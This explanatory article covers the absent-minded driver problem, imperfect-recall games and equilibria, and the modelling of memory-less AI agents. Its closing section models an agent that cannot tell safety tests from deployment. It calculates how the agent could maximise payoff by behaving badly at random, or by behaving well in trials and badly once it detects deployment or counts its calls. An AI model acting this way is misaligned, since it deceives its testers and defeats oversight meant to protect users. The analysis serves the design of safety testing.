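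Visit-weighted beliefs, which Piccione and Rubinstein call consistent, set the probability of being at a point to the probability of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to the whole information set. Run-weighted beliefs give each complete run that meets the information set its original probability divided by the probability that a run meets the set at all, so a run that meets it twice gets no extra weight. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced these beliefs too, calling them Z-consistent. To get a belief about the present location, they divide each run's probability equally among its visits to the set. Tewolde and colleagues call the two rules "generalized thirding" and "generalized double halving", names that come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember an earlier waking.

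If the choice settles every exit, the driver's beliefs have to change with p, because a different p would also have changed how often he reaches the second exit. With visit-weighted beliefs, his expected payoff is

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

The derivative is zero when 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, so p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The formula equals 2V(p)/(1 + p), where V(p) is the expected payoff from the bar. The factor of 2 appears because every drive with a positive payoff reaches two exits. Dividing by 1 + p gives an average per arrival, which the driver can raise by exiting more often, since that reduces the number of arrivals. But having fewer arrivals doesn't benefit him, because he receives one payoff per drive.

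Run-weighted beliefs avoid this problem. Every drive reaches at least one exit, so reaching one doesn't change the probability the driver assigned to each destination in the bar. The expected payoff is therefore still V(p), which is highest at p = 2/3.

The remaining combination uses run-weighted beliefs with a choice that applies only to the current exit. The probability of being at the first exit is 1 − p/2, which is 2/3 under the best plan, p = 2/3. Exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the driver would depart from that plan, as Piccione and Rubinstein point out. The two actions are worth the same when 3p² − 13p + 8 = 0, at p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74.

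| What the choice settles | Beliefs | Resulting p | Payoff from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exit only | visit-weighted | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This exit only | run-weighted | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Every exit | visit-weighted | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Every exit | run-weighted | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This exit and later ones, with the old belief | visit-weighted | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Visit-weighted beliefs therefore go with causal decision theory, and run-weighted beliefs with evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, a drive with two arrivals should count twice because the driver acts separately at each arrival. Under evidential decision theory, one choice already covers both arrivals, so counting the drive twice would count its payoff twice.

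Tewolde and colleagues list Briggs (2010) among the works that clarified how to combine each belief rule with a decision theory to make good decisions. They credit Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, along with Piccione and Rubinstein, with exact descriptions of both combinations. With run-weighted beliefs, a strategy is an evidential equilibrium if and only if its rule at each information set maximises the expected payoff from the start, given its rules at all other information sets. The description of causal equilibria, with visit-weighted beliefs, uses the slopes of the same payoff function. Without absentmindedness, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide because no run contains a second visit to the same information set that the theories could treat differently.

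### Why worse plans can also pass the test

Suppose the driver raises p by a small amount δ. If he makes the change only at the first exit, his expected payoff from the bar changes by (4 − 3p)δ. If he makes it only at the second, it changes by −3pδ. Making both changes gives

(4 − 6p)δ − 3δ².

For small δ, the last term is negligible, and the effect of changing the whole plan is the sum of the effects of changing one occasion at a time. The general formula is

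∂U/∂x(a | I) = F(I) × EU(a | I).

Here U is the expected payoff from the start, x(a | I) is the probability of action a at information set I, and F(I) is the expected number of visits to I. EU(a | I) is the expected payoff, under visit-weighted beliefs, of taking a once at I and following the plan on all other occasions. If the plan never reaches I, the slope is zero. Regret matching uses the product on the right as the score for action a.

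For the driver, F is 1 + p, and the slopes are the scores found earlier, 4 − 2p for continuing and 4p for exiting. Their difference is 4 − 6p, which is also the slope of V(p). So continuing looks better at an exit exactly when raising p slightly would improve the plan, and exiting looks better when lowering p slightly would.

This explains why a planning-optimal strategy always passes the causal test. If some action were better at an information set than following the strategy, shifting a little probability towards that action would raise U, and the strategy would not have been optimal. But a strategy can pass the test without being optimal, because the test depends only on the slope of U at that strategy. Tewolde and colleagues proved that the causal equilibria are exactly the strategies that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximizing U, and these can be far from the best plan.

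The payoffs that gave Gilboa's two selves a poor equilibrium, 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, provide a simple example here too. From the bar, the driver's expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 1 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p²,

and its slope is 4p − 1. The best plan is always to continue, which is worth 2. But always exiting is a causal equilibrium too. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first exit. Exiting gives him 1, while continuing would bring him to the second exit, where he would leave with 0. So he exits, and his plan is worth 1. There is a third equilibrium at p = 1/4, where both actions are worth 4/5 at an exit. From the bar this plan is worth 7/8, which is the lowest expected payoff that any p can give.

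The original driver faces a similar problem. Suppose that at each exit someone offers to end the drive at once for a payoff of 1.5. A driver who follows p = 2/3 and plans to refuse such offers values the drive at 8/5 when he reaches an exit. This is more than 1.5, so he refuses. If he planned to accept, he would end the drive at the first exit with 1.5, which is more than the 4/3 he expects at the start from refusing. Refusing is an equilibrium, although accepting is the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein quote Adam Grove and Halpern's remark on a related oddity, that the driver would refuse 4/3 on the road although he considered it a fair offer in the bar.

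The evidential version avoids both traps because it compares complete rules for an information set. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, its only equilibrium is always to continue. It can still fail when there are several information sets. In the planning example with actions L, C and R, where the expected payoff was 5lrx + r(1 − x), Tewolde and colleagues show that "always R, then Y" is an evidential equilibrium worth 1. The best plan is worth 5/4, but to reach it the agent would have to change its rules at both information sets together. "Always C, with X at the other information set" is worth 0 and passes the causal test but not the evidential one. If the agent kept X and mixed L and R equally, it would earn 5/4, but departing from C on only one occasion gains nothing.

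So every planning-optimal strategy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer. Neither implication holds in reverse. Even without absentmindedness, a suboptimal plan can be an equilibrium if changes at two different decisions help only when the agent makes both. For instance, the owner of the lost key might prefer the right drawer but gain nothing by changing only where he hides the key or only where he looks for it.

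An agent that only checks each action as it acts can therefore keep following a bad plan indefinitely. Aumann and colleagues accept this. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as saying that the driver can coordinate his actions only at the planning stage, because he is absent-minded. He has to choose the plan in the bar and still know at the exits which plan he chose.

Even the result that a planning-optimal strategy is also action-optimal assumes that the driver's information sets divide the decision points into separate groups. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who recognises the first exit when he is there, but at the second cannot tell which of the two it is. His information set at the second exit therefore contains both exits and overlaps with his information set at the first. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the assumption and constructs a case in which a planning-optimal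 strategy is not action-optimal. He also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

### Bets that lead to a certain loss

One way to argue against a set of beliefs is to show that an agent who holds them would accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Piccione and Rubinstein use a related argument against run-weighted beliefs. A fair coin determines whether a run contains one visit to an information set or two. At each visit, someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1.10 if the run has one visit and loses $1 if it has two. With run-weighted beliefs, the agent gives each kind of run a probability of 1/2, so it expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But in a run with two visits, it accepts twice and loses $2. It therefore wins $1.10 or loses $2 with equal probability, an average loss of 45 cents per run.

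The agent still makes money in half the runs, but one more bet, offered before the coin toss, makes a loss certain. The agent wins $1.50 if the run has two visits and loses $1.40 if it has one, so this bet also has an expected gain of 5 cents. An agent who accepts all the offers loses 30 cents in a run with one visit and 50 cents in a run with two.

An agent that judges each bet on its own is safe if it uses visit-weighted beliefs. It then assigns a probability of 1/3 to the run with one visit, so the repeated bet has an expected loss of 30 cents and the agent refuses it. An agent with run-weighted beliefs also refuses if it assumes that accepting now means accepting at every visit, because it then compares a gain of $1.10 with an equally likely loss of $2.

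Visit-weighted beliefs can lead an agent that reasons in this second way to accept losing bets. For example, it will accept a bet that wins $1 per visit in the run with two visits and loses $3 in the run with one, because it calculates an average gain of 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 of a dollar. The true average is a loss of 50 cents. If it has also taken an earlier bet that wins $2.80 in the run with one visit and loses $2.50 in the run with two, which it should consider favourable, it loses 20 cents overall in the first run and 50 cents in the second. Such bets test a belief rule together with an assumption about control, so they cannot show that a belief rule is correct by itself.

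This matters for a tempting argument for p = 0.53. Suppose the driver bets on whether he will end up somewhere safe, at home or in the motel, once in the bar and again at every exit he reaches. He makes the exit bet twice on safe drives and once on the others. If he judges each bet on its own, he avoids a certain loss only if his odds of safety at an exit are twice his odds in the bar. For p = 2/3, his odds are 2 to 1 in the bar, so they must be 4 to 1 at an exit, which is what visit-weighted beliefs give.

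This doesn't mean he should use these beliefs to choose a single p for both exits, as in the calculation that gave 0.53. That calculation assumes that his present choice also determines how he drives at the other exit, whereas in the betting argument he treats his bet there as outside his control. If he also treats his driving at the other exit as outside his control, visit-weighted beliefs lead to 2/3.

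### What people do in experiments

Huck and Müller had pairs of subjects play Gilboa's two selves. When the same pairs stayed together, the subjects learned to divide the roles, with one continuing and the other exiting. The results cannot show whether people depart from their plans, because Huck and Müller did not ask anyone for a plan covering both exits.

An experiment with 144 students in Jena in 2009 compared plans with later choices, in four versions with 36 students each. It built on a method by Cary Deck and Sudipta Sarangi, who made subjects absent-minded by giving them too many similar problems to remember. In the planning stage, each student saw 56 road maps, made from 14 sets of payoffs in four colours. For each map, the student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from that urn at both exits. In the action stage, every map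 appeared twice among 144 decisions, and the student filled an urn each time. In two versions, the first urn was used at the first exit and the second urn at the second exit. In the other two, the computer assigned the urns to the exits at random, so remembering a map could not help.

For ten of the payoff sets, Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis predicts more exiting on the road than in the plan. In every version, the students on average gave continuing a lower probability in the action stage for all ten sets, and all but three of the differences were statistically significant. The average probability of continuing was 69.0% of its planned level when the maps came in their natural order, and 85.1% when the computer assigned the exits. Memory probably played little part, since the students seem to have recognised a repeated map only about 2% to 3% of the time.

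The students made a second choice for each map even if they had exited at the first, in which case the second choice had no effect. Every run therefore contained two decisions, so visit-weighted and run-weighted beliefs were the same. For the driver's payoffs, both the causal and the evidential theory would recommend 2/3 in this design. Only a driver who resets his rule for later exits while keeping his old belief would want to switch to 1/3. The results were in the direction of that prediction, but they don't help decide between 2/3 and 0.53.

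These results may also have arisen because students sometimes acted as though they knew where they were, without making anything like Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation. Students exited more often when they guessed that they were at the second exit, even in the version where the guess could be no better than a coin toss. They also all completed the planning stage first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the difference.

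## What changes when other players are involved

A lone agent always has a best plan, even if it is hard to find. When there are several players, the best strategy for each depends on what the others do. The usual standard is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. By Kuhn's theorem, a game with perfect recall therefore also has one in behavioural strategies, but a game with an absent-minded player may not.

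### A game without an equilibrium

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Alice wins 1 from Bob if the choices match, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they differ. Suppose Bob must choose twice and can't tell the first occasion from the second. He follows the same rule each time, drawing heads with probability h. If his two draws agree, the result counts as his choice. If they differ, he forfeits and pays Alice 2.

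If Alice plays heads with probability a, Bob's expected payoff is

(1 − 2a)(2h − 1) − 4h(1 − h).

The first term comes from matching pennies. The second is the forfeit of 2 times 2h(1 − h), the probability that his draws differ.

In an equilibrium, Alice can't strictly prefer one side. If she did, she would always play it, Bob would do best to play the other side both times, and she would then want to switch. She is indifferent only if Bob is equally likely to draw two heads or two tails, so h must be 1/2. But then Bob's draws differ half the time, and his expected payoff is −1 whatever Alice does. Always playing heads would give him 1 − 2a, and always playing tails would give him 2a − 1. One of these is at least 0, so he would change his rule, and the game therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

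This game simplifies one from Fox and colleagues, in which Bob decides whether to turn over a coin. In their main text, Bob loses 2 only if he first keeps the coin heads up and then turns it. In their appendix proof, he loses for a mismatch in either order, and the forfeit is 1 in one place and 10 in another. Readers who need the original payoffs may want to check the game tree in the paper. The size of the forfeit doesn't matter in the simplified game, because h = 1/2 gives Bob −f/2 for any forfeit f > 0.

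### Why the usual proof fails

If Alice tosses a fair coin, the best payoff Bob can get is 0, which he gets by always choosing heads or by always choosing tails. If he instead chooses heads with probability 1/2 on each draw, he gets −1, because his draws can differ. The average of two best replies is therefore not always a best reply. The standard proof that a Nash equilibrium exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires every such average to be a best reply, so the proof does not apply here.

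Forgetfulness can cause the same failure. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty shoot-out adapted from Philipp Wichardt. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again when she kicks. She can succeed only if both choices agree. If Bob were forgetful in this way, he would have separate probabilities h₁ and h₂ for his two draws. Alice would then be indifferent only if h₁ + h₂ = 1, in which case Bob's draws would differ at least half the time. He would still lose at least 1 on average, and a deterministic plan would still be better.

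In this game, Bob can secure at most −1 if he must announce his rule first, and Alice can hold him to 0 if she must announce hers first. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a game where one player's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium exactly when these two values are equal, so this game has none. They also show that if neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, the values differ by at most 2ε. Because the gap here is 1, at least one player can always gain 1/2 or more by switching, so the game has no close approximation to an equilibrium either.

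### What mixed strategies restore, and what they cost

If Bob can toss a coin once and use the result both times, he never forfeits. When he and Alice both toss fair coins, each has an expected payoff of 0 and neither can gain by changing policy. Fox and colleagues apply Nash's theorem to show that every multi-agent influence diagram has an equilibrium in mixed policies. Because a mixed policy's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it assigns to deterministic policies, any average of best replies is also a best reply.

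However, an absent-minded player can lose value by drawing once instead of separately at each decision. Suppose the forfeit becomes a bonus, so that Alice pays Bob 2 whenever his draws differ. In behavioural strategies, both players using probability 1/2 is an equilibrium, and Bob expects 1. With a mixed strategy, his draws never differ, so the game reduces to ordinary matching pennies and he expects 0. The driver's expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1 for the same reason, even though he has no opponent.

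A player who is only forgetful never pays this price. Such a player can draw an action for every information set before the game, using the probabilities in the behavioural strategy. No information set comes up twice in a run, so the outcomes have the same probabilities as before, whatever the opponents do. (With the bonus, forgetful Bob would simply plan heads first and tails second, and collect 2 every time.)

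The guarantee also depends on Bob being able to carry the result of his toss to both decisions. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their analysis because carrying the result would amount to a form of memory. A modeller should allow mixed strategies only if the agent has a stored random number or something equivalent. Mixed strategies can also be much longer to write down. With ten separate yes-or-no decisions and no observations, a behavioural strategy takes 10 numbers to specify, while a mixed strategy can take 1,023.

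As with the driver's random seed, a variable C with its own rule node represents Bob's single draw:

```
ΠC ---> C ----> B1 ----> U <---- A
        |                ^
        +-----> B2 ------+
```

The diagram has no arrow from C to Alice's decision A because Alice doesn't see the result. If she did, she would win every time.

If an outside mediator rather than Bob sets the probabilities of C's values, C becomes a chance variable, and its values can serve as recommendations to several players. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution of recommendations that no player can gain by disobeying. Fox and colleagues also define a version in which the mediator gives each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision it applies to. In their example, a job applicant is hardworking or lazy with equal probability and sends an employer one of two free signals. The mediator picks one signal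 at random as a password and tells it to the applicant only if the applicant is hardworking. The employer hires anyone who sends the password, and a lazy applicant guesses it half the time. The applicant's expected payoff is 3.5 and the employer's is 6.5. In every ordinary correlated equilibrium, these payoffs are 0 and 6, because an applicant who receives the whole plan in advance learns the password even if lazy.

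A mediator of this kind doesn't remove absentmindedness. All the recommendations come from one deterministic policy, so two decisions that share a rule and have no observation to distinguish them always receive the same recommendation. The mediator can't tell the driver to continue at the first exit and leave at the second.

### A test that absent-minded players pass by mistake

Mechanised graphs offer a quick way to show that a game has an equilibrium in behavioural policies. An arrow from one rule node to another means that the first rule can affect which second rule is best. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own rule nodes form no cycle. If every agent has sufficient recall, such an equilibrium exists.

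Forgetful Bob correctly fails the test. His best rule for each choice depends on his rule for the other, so his two rule nodes form a cycle. Absent-minded Bob has only one rule node, which cannot form a cycle on its own, so he passes the test even though his game has no equilibrium.

Fox and colleagues explain in a footnote that the test assumes each rule node governs a single decision, but they don't repeat this condition when they state the guarantee. Readers can check the condition before using the test by counting the arrows from each rule node to decisions. If any rule node has more than one, the guarantee doesn't apply.

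### Games that return to the same state

A player in a Markov game often follows an unchanging policy, which uses the same rule whenever a state comes up, so all steps share one rule node. Fox and colleagues note that Markov games without a last step may have no equilibrium in such policies. They attribute this to absentmindedness because an equilibrium is guaranteed if players can use a different rule at each step. A small example suggests that this explanation is too general.

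Bob is hiding in a house. In each round he stays or leaves, while Alice searches the house or watches the road. He loses 2 to her if he stays while she searches, 4 if he leaves while she watches the road, and nothing otherwise. Leaving ends the game, and there are at most two rounds. Each player uses the same rule in both rounds.

The game has no equilibrium in unchanging policies. Suppose Bob leaves with probability q. The expected number of rounds is 2 − q, and his expected loss per round is 2(1 − q) if Alice searches and 4q if she watches the road. She is indifferent only at q = 1/3, where his total expected loss is 4/3 × 5/3, or about 2.22. But if she searches with probability s, he expects to lose 4s by always staying and 4(1 − s) by always leaving. The smaller of these losses is at most 2, so q = 1/3 is never a best reply. If q is below 1/3, Alice always searches, so Bob should always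 leave. If q is above 1/3, she always watches the road, so he should always stay.

An equilibrium exists if the players can use a different rule in each round. Bob leaves with probability 1/3 in both rounds, while Alice searches with probability 4/9 in the first round and 2/3 in the second. So far this agrees with Fox and colleagues.

If the game has no last round and instead continues with probability 1/2 whenever Bob stays, the players may face the same state many times without knowing how often they have done so. An equilibrium in unchanging policies still exists, in which Bob leaves with probability 1/3 and Alice searches with probability 1/2. Bob's expected loss from leaving is 2. If he stays, he loses 1 now and, with probability 1/2, an expected 2 more later, so his expected loss is also 2.

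The difference is that every visit to the house now has the same future. An action that is best on one visit is best on all of them, so Bob can mix his best actions without lowering his expected payoff. In the two-round version, as on the driver's road, two occasions look alike but lead to different futures. More generally, Fink and Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that every Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium in unchanging policies if the players observe the state and discount later payoffs at a constant rate.

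Without discounting, a game may have no equilibrium for reasons unrelated to memory. In the Big Match, which David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson analysed in 1968, players care about their long-run average payoff, and one of them can make the current round's result permanent. That player has no optimal strategy even with perfect memory. Absentmindedness therefore explains only some cases in which Markov games lack an equilibrium, and it does not always prevent one.

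Splitting each shared rule node into one node per round before looking for cycles does not fix the test for sufficient recall. In the two-round game, Bob's best choice in the second round doesn't depend on his rule for the first, so the split graph has no cycle among his rule nodes, and the same is true of Alice's. The split graph therefore passes the test, even though the game with shared rules has no equilibrium.

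### Teams

Game theorists often treat a team with a common goal as one player with imperfect recall. This "player" has forgotten what one member saw or did by the time another member acts. Fox and colleagues associate forgetfulness with members who don't know what their teammates did, and absentmindedness with members who don't know whether a teammate has acted.

The second condition is not quite enough. Suppose two nurses visit a patient who needs exactly one dose of a drug, and neither knows whether the other has already visited. If the hospital can tell one nurse to give the dose and the other not to, the patient always gets the right amount. The team is not absent-minded in this case, because each nurse has her own rule and knows which one it is. The team faces the driver's difficulty only if both nurses have to follow the same instruction. If that instruction is "give the dose with probability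 g", the patient gets exactly one dose with probability 2g(1 − g), which is at most 1/2.

Mixed strategies correspond to a team that coordinates its random choices in advance, and behavioural strategies to a team whose members randomise separately. When members can follow different rules, coordinating in advance can help them against an opponent, because it makes the team unpredictable while keeping its members' actions compatible. A shared coin toss would not help the two nurses who follow the same instruction, because they would give either two doses or none.

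Carminati and colleagues study contests between two such teams, assuming that everyone knows how many moves have been made. Even without absentmindedness, finding a strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is hard. When team members randomise separately, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. When they coordinate in advance, it is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, which lies between NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

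### Weaker equilibria

The causal and evidential equilibria from the previous section extend to several players if each player also takes the others' strategies as given. A lone agent always has both kinds of equilibrium, because its best plan is an equilibrium of both kinds. With opponents, an evidential equilibrium may not exist. When each player has only one information set, evidential equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria. The matching-pennies game with the forfeit is such a game and has no Nash equilibrium, so it has no evidential equilibrium.

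Causal equilibria always exist, but they may not be attractive. Bob's game has five. In one, both players use probability 1/2. If Bob's other draw is a fair toss, heads and tails give him the same expected payoff on this draw, so he has no reason to change it. Yet h = 1/2 is the worst rule he could use against a fair coin. In two others, Bob and Alice both always play heads or both always play tails. Bob doesn't change a single draw because he would then lose 2 instead of 1. His expected payoff in these three equilibria is −1. In the last two, Alice always plays one side and Bob picks that side with probability 3/4 on each draw. His expected payoff is then −1.25 whichever side he picks on a single draw, so he has no reason to change it.

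Causal and evidential equilibria also differ in how hard they are to compute. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an approximate causal equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes it about as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium in a game with perfect recall. Distinguishing games that have an exact Nash equilibrium from games without even an approximate one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The same holds for evidential equilibria, even when each player has one information set and no path passes through it more than four times. Deciding whether an exact Nash or evidential equilibrium exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

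Some restricted games are easier to analyse. In *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) study players who forget only their own earlier actions. Such a player can find a best reply in polynomial time, and they give an exact condition for an equilibrium to exist. But they also prove that some questions about existence are NP-hard.

Absentmindedness can also leave a game with several equilibria. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) includes a two-round negotiation in which neither the proposer nor the responder knows which round it is. The proposer makes either a fair offer, which the responder always accepts, or one that favours the proposer. If the proposer makes the favourable offer with probability s and the responder accepts it with probability r, the responder's belief that this is the first round is 1/(1 + (1 − r)s). This is the driver's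 formula 1/(1 + p), with p replaced by (1 − r)s, the probability that bargaining continues. In one equilibrium the proposer always gets its preferred terms, and in another it always makes the fair offer. In a third, both sides randomise and agreement may come late.

### When better memory makes everyone worse off

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure what a player gains from perfect recall. They split the player's information sets just enough for it to remember everything it once knew. The value of recall is the player's payoff after this change divided by its payoff before. For the driver, the payoff rises from 4/3 to 4, so the value of recall is 3.

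For a single agent without chance moves, the paths in the tree give an upper bound on the factor by which perfect recall can multiply the payoff. For each endpoint, suppose the agent chooses each action in the proportion that the path there requires. To get home, the driver must continue once and exit once, so he chooses each with probability 1/2 and succeeds a quarter of the time, which contributes 4 × 1/4 = 1. To reach the motel, he always continues, which also contributes 1. The bound is the highest payoff divided by the largest contribution, which here is 4/1 = 4, compared with the true value of 3. The bound is exact in some problems, such as one where an agent must choose left n/2 times and then right n/2 times to earn anything. Without memory, its best chance of success is 1/2ⁿ, so perfect recall multiplies its payoff by 2ⁿ.

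A lone agent that plays optimally can't lose from remembering more, since it can ignore what it remembers. With other players, better recall can hurt everyone, as Berker and colleagues show with an investment bot called Bobble. Alice can walk away or start with a free trial. If the bot cheats in the trial, the game ends and she receives compensation. If it cooperates, it gets her money and can invest it honestly or steal it. The bot can't tell whether the trial is over.

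Some illustrative payoffs show how this works:

| Outcome | Alice | Bobble |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 1 | 0 |
| Bobble cheats in the trial | 2 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates twice | 10 | 10 |
| Bobble cooperates, then cheats | 0 | 15 |

With perfect recall, the bot would cooperate in the trial and then cheat, so Alice walks away and they get 1 and 0. An absent-minded bot that cooperates with probability c expects

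10c² + 15c(1 − c) = 15c − 5c²,

which is highest at c = 1. It always cooperates, Alice trusts it, and both get 10. The result doesn't require cheating to be unprofitable, only that the prize is at most 20, twice the reward for cooperating. If the prize were 30, the bot would cooperate with probability 3/4, and Alice would still do better by trusting it.

The bot benefits from its poor memory only because Alice knows about it. If it secretly kept a step counter, it could take her money after the trial, and if she suspected this, she would walk away. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) therefore studies players who can commit to forgetting, and assumes that the other players see them do it.

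## How to model AI agents that are run repeatedly without memory

A language model computes its output from its input alone, so developers often build a forgetful agent without intending to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as memory-less between calls, where a call is one request to the model and the output it returns. Chatbots appear to remember a conversation because the software around them resends the earlier messages with each new one. If the software leaves those messages out, the model has no record of its earlier calls. Whether such an agent is absent-minded depends on what else its input contains.

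### When the driver's problem applies

An agent is absent-minded if two calls in one run can receive the same input. The input includes everything that could influence the output, such as files the agent can read and results from its tools. A run consists of all the calls that jointly determine one payoff.

By this test, many agents that store no memories are not absent-minded. Suppose a coding agent starts every session with the same instructions and no record of the previous one. If it finds the project half done, it can infer that this is not the first session. A clock, a log or a session number would also let it tell the sessions apart. Retraining between two sessions also matters, because the agent then follows a different rule in the second session, even if its input is the same.

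Inputs can also overlap only some of the time, as with the driver's counter that sometimes sticks. To estimate the overlap, a developer can save the complete inputs of first and second calls and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the agent probably can't distinguish them either, although a more capable agent might detect cues the classifier missed.

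The calls can also run in parallel. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) describe a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones, out of contact with its developers for a day at a time. The developers want to learn which content works. Suppose there are two phones and two kinds of content, and the developers learn something only if each phone shows a different kind. Like the two nurses who follow the same instruction, the phones then succeed at most half the time, which they achieve by tossing separate coins. If each phone's input includes its serial number, and one number is odd and the other even, a rule that assigns one kind of content to odd numbers and the other to even numbers always succeeds. Without serial numbers, the case has the same structure as the driver's, because a tree has to place one phone's decision after the other's, and both decisions belong to one information set.

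Absentmindedness makes no difference to the best plan if the payoffs of the calls add up. Suppose a translation service receives the same sentence twice in a day, and the value of each translation doesn't depend on the other. The total payoff is then linear in the probabilities that the service's rule assigns to each possible translation, so the service can treat each call as a separate decision and has no reason to randomise.

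### How the software draws each output

As a program, the driver's problem calls the same function twice with the same input:

```
if agent(input) == "exit": payoff = 0
else if agent(input) == "exit": payoff = 4
else: payoff = 1
```

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it then picks one. The best payoff depends on how it picks:

| How the software produces the answers | Best expected payoff |
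|---|---|
| A separate random draw for each call | 4/3 |
| The most probable answer every time | 1 |
| Random draws that restart from the same seed at each call | 1 |
| Any of these, with a reliable step number in the input | 4 |

These values are calculated from the driver's formulas, not measured on a language model. They apply to an agent that follows the best rule the software allows.

Settings that look like technical details can therefore change the decision problem. Developers often fix the random seed to make results reproducible. If each call restarts the generator from that seed, identical inputs produce identical answers, as with the number written on the driver's hand. A cache that returns the first answer to every repeated request has the same effect. Conversely, a fresh random number in each input lets a deterministic model randomise, as in Wei Dai's program.

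If the model reasons in writing before it answers, its probability of continuing is the total probability of the reasoning texts that end in "continue". This can differ from the probability that the reasoning recommends. For example, a model may correctly work out that it should continue two times in three, and then answer "continue" nearly every time because that is the more likely of the two answers.

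*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect such errors. It tested 17 models in a guessing game in which they were supposed to have a number in mind. With ten possible numbers, a model that had settled on one should say "yes" to that number and "no" to the others, so the shares of "yes" answers across the ten numbers should add up to 1. Most models instead said "no" far too often whatever the number, and most were biased towards 7. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. The result suggests that the models did not carry a hidden choice from one question to the next, as the driver's problem assumes. It also suggests that developers who need a probability of exactly 2/3 should have the software, rather than the model, make the random draw.

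However, the guessing game does not involve planning or payoffs. No published experiments appear to test how language models choose in the driver's problem itself. The 2026 benchmark tested only optimisation algorithms, not language models, on problems of this kind.

### A test the agent cannot tell from real use

Safety testing is the application where absentmindedness matters most. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate it with a small problem in which a tester may run up to two trials of an agent before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell a trial from deployment. The tester runs a first trial with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves well, the tester runs a second trial, again with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves badly in a trial, the run ends and the agent gets 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well.

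```
chance ---1/5---> deployment [I] ---badly---> 10
   |                   |
  4/5                  +-----------well----> 1
   |
trial [I] ---badly---> 0
   |
  well
   |
chance ---1/5---> deployment [I], as above
   |
  4/5
   |
trial [I] ---badly---> 0
   |
  well
   |
deployment [I], as above
```

Let g be the probability that the agent behaves well at a call. It reaches deployment without a trial with probability 0.2, after one trial with probability 0.8 × g × 0.2 = 0.16g, and after two with probability (0.8g)² = 0.64g². Once deployed, it expects 10(1 − g) + g = 10 − 9g. Its expected payoff is therefore

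U(g) = (10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) = 2 − 0.2g + 4.96g² − 5.76g³.

The slope, −0.2 + 9.92g − 17.28g², is zero at about g = 0.021, which is a local minimum, and g = 0.553, which is the best plan and is worth about 2.43. Always behaving well is worth 1, while always behaving badly is worth 2 because the tester skips the first trial one time in five.

Always behaving badly is also a causal equilibrium. Suppose the agent expects to behave badly at every other call. It is then at the first call of the run, which is a trial with probability 0.8 and deployment with probability 0.2. Behaving badly now is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Behaving well now gets 1 if this call is deployment, which contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If this call is a trial, the agent passes, and with probability 0.2 the next call is deployment, where it will behave badly and get 10. This contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6. Behaving well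 is therefore worth 1.8 in total, so the agent prefers to behave badly. The local minimum at g = 0.021 is a third equilibrium, where the two actions are worth the same.

What the agent can achieve, and what this means for the tester, again depends on the information and randomness available:

| What the agent has | Best rule | Its expected payoff | Runs that end with bad behaviour in deployment |
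|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random draws | behave well with probability 0.55 | 2.43 | 22% |
| Deterministic output, or one seed | always behave badly | 2 | 20% |
| A reliable step number | behave well at calls 1 and 2, badly at call 3 | 6.76 | 64% |
| A reliable sign of deployment | behave well in trials, badly in deployment | 10 | 100% |

An agent that knows the step number is no longer absentminded. It is still uncertain whether each of its first two calls is a trial, but a third call can only be deployment. A tester who hides every other difference between trials and deployment but lets the agent count its calls therefore loses most of the protection.

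The first two rows show that an agent can plan better without making much difference to the tester. The agent that randomises reaches deployment in 48% of runs, compared with 20% for the one that always behaves badly. But once deployed, it behaves badly less than half the time, so almost the same proportion of runs end in harm.

### What more tests can achieve

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) distinguishes two benefits of tests that an agent cannot tell from deployment. Screening means that misaligned agents, whose goals conflict with the tester's, sometimes reveal themselves in a test. Disciplining means that even misaligned agents that pass behave well some of the time in deployment, because they follow the same rule there as in the test.

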